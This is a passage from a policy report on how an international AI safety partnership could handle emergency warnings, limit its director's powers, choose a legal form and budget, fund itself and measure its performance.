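In principle, GPAI's written procedure can be as fast as the director. The delegated body differs from GPAI because it has a right to the information and no single member can block the warning. The right to information probably matters more. A director with broad powers but no reports from developers would have learned of the pause when the public did, whereas GPAI could at least have tried its two-day procedure if developers had been required to report to it.

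In all three cases, Chinese developers would hear nothing unless somebody chose to tell them, even though they may run similar research models. The director should therefore be able to send non-members a short public version of a warning. According to SESEC, the Council of the World AI Cooperation Organization can admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A partnership with the right legal status might then have a regular place to deliver these warnings.

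### How much error to accept

A director who decides in a day will sometimes be wrong. How much that matters depends on what the decision makes other people do.

Suppose that thirty health ministries each spend €100,000 checking their software after a warning, for a total of €3 million. If an early warning about a real flaw prevents €150 million of damage, the warning is worth sending when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 2 percent. If the director could instead order a developer to stop training, at a cost of €50 million for the same benefit, the chance would have to exceed one in three. These figures are invented, but they show why a director can safely have the power to warn long before anyone should consider granting the power to stop training.

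Warnings become less useful if there are too many, even if each one takes little effort. If staff sent one every time the chance of a real flaw reached 2 percent, as many as 49 in 50 could be false alarms, and officials would stop reading them. Staff should state in each warning how confident they are, so that a ministry can treat a 5 percent chance differently from a 90 percent chance.

If a second officer must agree, the officers will raise fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies. Suppose each officer judges independently, recognises 90 percent of real emergencies, and mistakes 10 percent of harmless incidents for emergencies.

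| Who can act | Real emergencies recognised | Harmless incidents that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either officer alone | 99% | 19% |
| The director alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both officers together | 81% | 1% |

In practice both officers would read the same report and might make the same mistake, so a second opinion would help less than the table implies. One remedy is to give the second officer a separate source, such as a call to the evaluator who found the problem. A partnership could let either officer send a warning but require both to agree before asking a developer to do something expensive.

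### Safeguards for emergency powers

The founding text should list the director's emergency powers and exclude all others. Reasonable powers would be sending warnings, asking developers questions and summoning ministers. If members later want to add the power to request a pause, they should vote on it when there is no emergency.

Every emergency measure should expire on a fixed date. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. AI warnings should expire much sooner, perhaps after a week, because the facts change faster.

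The rule for extending a measure matters as much as the expiry date. If an extension requires consensus, a developer's home government can end the measure by refusing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a proposed treaty that would restrict AI development for five years. An organisation set up during that time would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The paper also offers a variation in which a chosen subset of signatories could approve the move to the next phase. A partnership could use the same idea for emergencies by naming, say, seven members in advance and letting any five of them extend a warning. Those seats should rotate, since a permanent group would soon look like a privileged inner circle.

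The director should hand a decision to a deputy if it concerns a former employer or a company in which the director owns shares. Nationality alone should not disqualify a director, because such a rule would exclude most people who have worked at a frontier laboratory.

Within 30 days of each emergency, people who took no part in the decision should review it. They should see the confidential evidence, hear from the developer, and publish what the staff knew and when. The review should also cover cases where the director decided not to send a warning, because otherwise staff will hear about every false alarm but never about the emergencies they missed.

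Members should be able to dismiss a director who hides evidence or favours a company, but not one who sends a reasonable warning that turns out to be wrong. A director who fears dismissal for a false alarm will wait until the danger is certain, and by then the hospitals may already be offline.

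## Set the legal form, the budget and the review

The partnership's legal form determines who can hire staff and sign contracts with developers, and its budget limits how many tasks those staff can carry out. A director can send a warning only if somebody employs the director, pays for the duty desk and has the right to hold a developer's confidential information.

### Four legal forms

Governments can cooperate through a joint declaration, a memorandum of understanding (MoU), an agency that an existing organisation creates by its own decision, or a treaty. An MoU sets out who will do what, usually as a political promise with no legal force.

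| Form | Time to set up | Binding force | Leaving | Secrets and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Weeks or months | None in law | A signatory just stops | Cannot hold secrets or hire anyone; signatories must lend staff |
| MoU | Months | Usually none | Short notice, or none | Can set rules for handling secrets; staff stay with their own governments |
| Agency created by decision | Several months to a year or more | Binds the host organisation, and members as far as the host's rules allow | Depends on the host's rules | Can use the host's legal protections, contracts and payroll |
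| Treaty | A year to many years | Binding on states that ratify | Often a year's notice | Can create its own protections and staff |

An MoU can be enough for operational work between governments that trust each other. Britain and the United States signed one on AI safety in April 2024, five months after announcing their testing institutes. The institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model later that year. But an MoU doesn't create a legal body, so a partnership of nine governments would need one of them to sign every contract with a developer.

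An agency inside an existing organisation avoids that problem. OECD decisions need every member's agreement, but a member can abstain, and the decision then doesn't apply to it. Finland, France and Greece abstained when the OECD created the International Energy Agency in 1974, and the other members went ahead. The United States could likewise abstain and let an AI agency go ahead, but it could also block the agency. Countries outside the OECD could still take part, as they can in GPAI, which a country joins by exchanging letters with the OECD once the existing members agree.

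Treaties can be slow to take effect even when countries sign them quickly. China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the treaty a year later, but each still had to ratify it. For alerts, standards and joint evaluations, founders should probably choose an agency inside an existing organisation and use an MoU until the agency opens. A treaty is worth the wait for cross-border inspections because they need a legal right that an MoU can't give.

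Secrecy also depends on who can get security clearance. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but the common British clearances usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. An international agency that relied on its host's vetting would therefore struggle to hire from most of its member countries. NATO has each country vet its own nationals under shared rules, and an AI agency could do the same.

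The US testing centre shows what can happen to a body with a weak legal basis. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired and fired a director within days in April, the next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

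Some people think the move could bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, though it would not keep out political pressure. The founders of an international agency should give its director a fixed term and require a two-thirds vote to change its mission.

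### A rotating host or a permanent secretariat

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 had no permanent staff. The host country chose the guests and the agenda. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, compared three ways to support such a series:

- The host does most of the work, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but records and knowledge can disappear when the host changes.
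- A small core team stays on from one summit to the next, while each host keeps control of much of the agenda.
- A permanent secretariat runs everything. It gives the most continuity but costs more, takes longer to negotiate and may favour the organisation that houses it.

They recommended the small core team partly because a leader who can shape a summit has a reason to put political effort into it. The first two summits support this argument. Britain got 28 governments and the EU to discuss frontier risks, and Britain and South Korea then got safety commitments from companies on several continents.

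The same freedom lets each host change the focus. Velasco and colleagues urged the series to stay focused on advanced AI, but the New Delhi summit a year later produced only broad voluntary principles. The series also had no permanent office to pursue the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul and never published them. An office might not have persuaded those companies to publish, but it could at least have kept a public list of them.

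An operational partnership needs permanent staff, because a duty desk cannot move to another capital every year. The partnership's chair can still rotate, with the previous, current and next chairs preparing meetings together. Rotation would keep some of the political interest that hosting brings without putting the alerts at risk.

The choice of host for the secretariat affects both trust and funding. Velasco and colleagues point out that China does not belong to the OECD, so it might distrust staff based there. A national institute would be a worse host because foreign governments can fund an international organisation much more easily. Brookings reports that foreign governments found it nearly impossible to give money to GPAI's centres in Canada and France, because that meant paying another government.

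### How voluntary standards gain force

A partnership without binding powers can still change what companies do if its members use their own powers to make its standards binding. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, cannot make law, but its members write its rules on bank capital into national law, which banks must then follow.

Similarly, Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice built on commitments made at the AI summits. Even though the AI Act had already been agreed, the European Commission could not enforce the related duties until more than two years after companies made their promises in Seoul.

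Government purchasing can be quicker. The United States and Canada have jointly run a programme since 1995 that certifies encryption products. US federal agencies must buy certified products when they use encryption to protect sensitive information, so companies around the world pay approved laboratories to test theirs. An AI partnership could use the same steps:

1. Members adopt a test standard and approve laboratories that can apply it.
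2. Each health ministry states in its tenders that it will buy only AI systems with a current certificate.
3. A developer takes the test or loses the contract.

The certificate would cover only the product on sale, so ministries should add a condition about the supplier, such as a duty to report serious incidents involving any of its models, including those it uses only internally. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but suppliers would find it harder to refuse 20 ministries with the same clause.

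Members can also keep untested products off their markets, though trade law complicates this. World Trade Organization rules favour national product requirements that follow international standards. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the organisation's Appellate Body found in 2012 that one standard did not count as international, because countries needed an invitation to join the group behind it. GPAI admits members only by consensus, so its standards might not count either. A partnership could avoid the problem by taking its test methods to an open standards body and restricting only its confidential work.

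Under the White House's plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies could then write the standards themselves. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, can discipline them because federal law requires most brokers to belong, and a government regulator oversees it. An AI version that companies could leave at will would have much less power over them.

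### What each budget can buy

Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in total. Brookings does not break the estimate down, so founders need to check it against the tasks they have chosen.

GPAI's dues for joining countries, at €20,000 a year, are far too low for this. Even if all 47 members paid them, they would raise €940,000, or about $1.1 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. GPAI can manage because it relies on the OECD's core budget, but a new body without such a host would need more income.

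Pay is the easiest cost to estimate. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers. A tester paid £110,000, near the middle of that range, costs the employer about £144,000 including pension contributions and payroll tax. That is roughly $193,000 at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

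Keeping one person on the duty desk around the clock takes six employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee covers about 1,600 of them after leave and training. The illustrative budget below is for $6 million a year. The staff costs are rounded, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Duty desk: six staff at $150,000 | $0.9 million |
| Ten technical specialists at $200,000 | $2.0 million |
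| Director, lawyers and other staff: eight at $150,000 | $1.2 million |
| Secure systems, vetting and offices | $0.8 million |
| Meetings, translation and civil society's costs | $0.5 million |
| Outside review | $0.2 million |
| Reserve | $0.4 million |
| Total | $6.0 million |

Ten specialists can design a shared test, check national institutes' results and help to draft standards, but they cannot test every frontier model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does that kind of testing, has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. If each staff member cost £144,000, their pay would take up only about a fifth of the budget, so founders who budget only for salaries will greatly underestimate the cost of a testing institute. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

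HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. By contrast, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress allocated $10 million to the US testing centre, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency.

| Annual sum | Tasks it can pay for | What is still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
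| $1.1 million: GPAI's joining dues from all 47 members | An alert desk with one person on duty | Standards, testing and almost everything else |
| $5–7 million: the Brookings minimum | Alerts, standards, convening ministers, and coordinating members' tests | Regular testing by its own staff |
| $10 million: the US centre | A small testing team | Broad coverage of developers and risks |
| $89 million: the British institute | Regular tests before release, and research | Compliance checks, unless governments also grant a right to inspect |

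A partnership should therefore start with the Brookings sum of $6 million only if some of its members have their own testing institutes. Otherwise, the money will pay for a good contact list and some well-written standards, but little independent knowledge of frontier models.

### Who pays, and what they can ask for

Dues from governments are the steadiest source of funding, as long as no government pays too much of the total. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. If the Paris Declaration's nine governments split an annual budget of $6 million equally, each would pay about $667,000, which is trivial for Japan but not for Sierra Leone. Dues should therefore rise with the size of a member's economy, with no member paying more than perhaps a quarter of the budget.

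Voluntary grants suit governments that want to pay for a particular project. But they made GPAI's staffing unstable. They also let the donor decide which work goes ahead, and a government is unlikely to fund a test that might embarrass its own leading developer.

A compulsory levy would make the companies that create the risks pay for oversight of those risks, and they could not withdraw the money after a bad test result. But a partnership cannot tax anyone, so member governments would have to pass laws and collect the levy themselves. The EU already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income to fund their supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. An AI levy should not be based on profit, because a developer that spends all its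 income on chips could report a loss and pay nothing. A charge of 0.01 percent on $60 billion of AI revenue would raise $6 million.

Voluntary contributions from companies arrive faster but make a partnership more dependent on its donors. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a British fund for research on keeping AI under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Research grants are a fairly safe use of such money if the company has no say in who receives them.

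Gifts of computing and model access need more care. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, while the government is spending £100 million on it. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. A laboratory that builds its work around one company's models may also find it expensive to switch. Credits would be particularly unsuitable for an evaluator, which should not depend on a developer's goodwill to test that developer's product.

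Philanthropy can pay for work that governments neglect, such as training testers from poorer countries. But it isn't always independent of the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. Foundations also change their priorities, so a partnership should not use their grants to pay its duty staff.

The safest arrangement is for dues to cover the alert desk and the secretariat in full. A levy could pay for testing, and grants could pay for research and training. If a donor left, the partnership would lose a project but could still send warnings.

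### Measure what the partnership does

Meetings and reports are easy to count, but they say little about whether a partnership can act. Four measures would tell members more.

| Measure | Who collects it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to notice | The duty desk, from automatic time stamps | Staff may start the clock late, or send vague warnings quickly |
| Share of frontier models tested before release | Testing institutes, using a list of models agreed in advance | A one-day test counts as much as a six-week one, and models used only internally may not count at all |
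| Share of recommendations adopted | Members report; outside reviewers check a sample | Staff may recommend only what governments already plan to do |
| Share of serious incidents known to the partnership before they became public | Outside reviewers | Incidents that stay secret never enter the count |

The partnership should publish its slowest warning time as well as the median, because a median can hide the most serious delay. If the desk sends nine warnings within two hours each and the tenth takes six days, the median is still no more than two hours. A warning should count as delivered only when an official in the receiving country has confirmed receiving it. The partnership should also record when the developer discovered the problem, since a fast desk is little use if the company waited a month to report it.

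The partnership should report how many models it has tested alongside a list of all the models that qualify for testing. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), reports that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, which would be good coverage if there were 40 such models but poor coverage if there were 100. An independent panel should decide which models go on the list, because developers could otherwise leave one off by calling it a minor update. For each model, the partnership should state how many days testers had and whether they could test it without safeguards.

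Like the Financial Action Task Force, reviewers should assess a government's commitment to follow a recommendation separately from what it does in practice. A ministry may agree to keep an emergency contact, for example, but leave calls unanswered all weekend. A low adoption rate isn't always a bad sign, since governments often don't welcome useful advice.

The staff should not check their own figures. Audit offices from two member countries could do this each year. The pair would change every two years, and neither office would come from the country that hosts the secretariat. The auditors would need access to confidential records, and civil society representatives with clearance should be able to comment on the findings.

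The partnership's mandate should expire after five years, when the guaranteed budget ends, unless members renew it. An expiry date makes governments decide whether the body still deserves their money. But it also gives staff a reason to leave in the final year, and if renewal required consensus, any member could block it. Reviewers should therefore report by the end of the third year, and members should decide on renewal six months later, by a two-thirds majority. That leaves 18 months to renew contracts or close the organisation properly.

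If the vote fails or never happens, the alert desk should continue for one more year while members find it another host. The duty to protect developers' secrets should never expire, because a company will not hand over a test result if the promise to protect it could lapse in five years.
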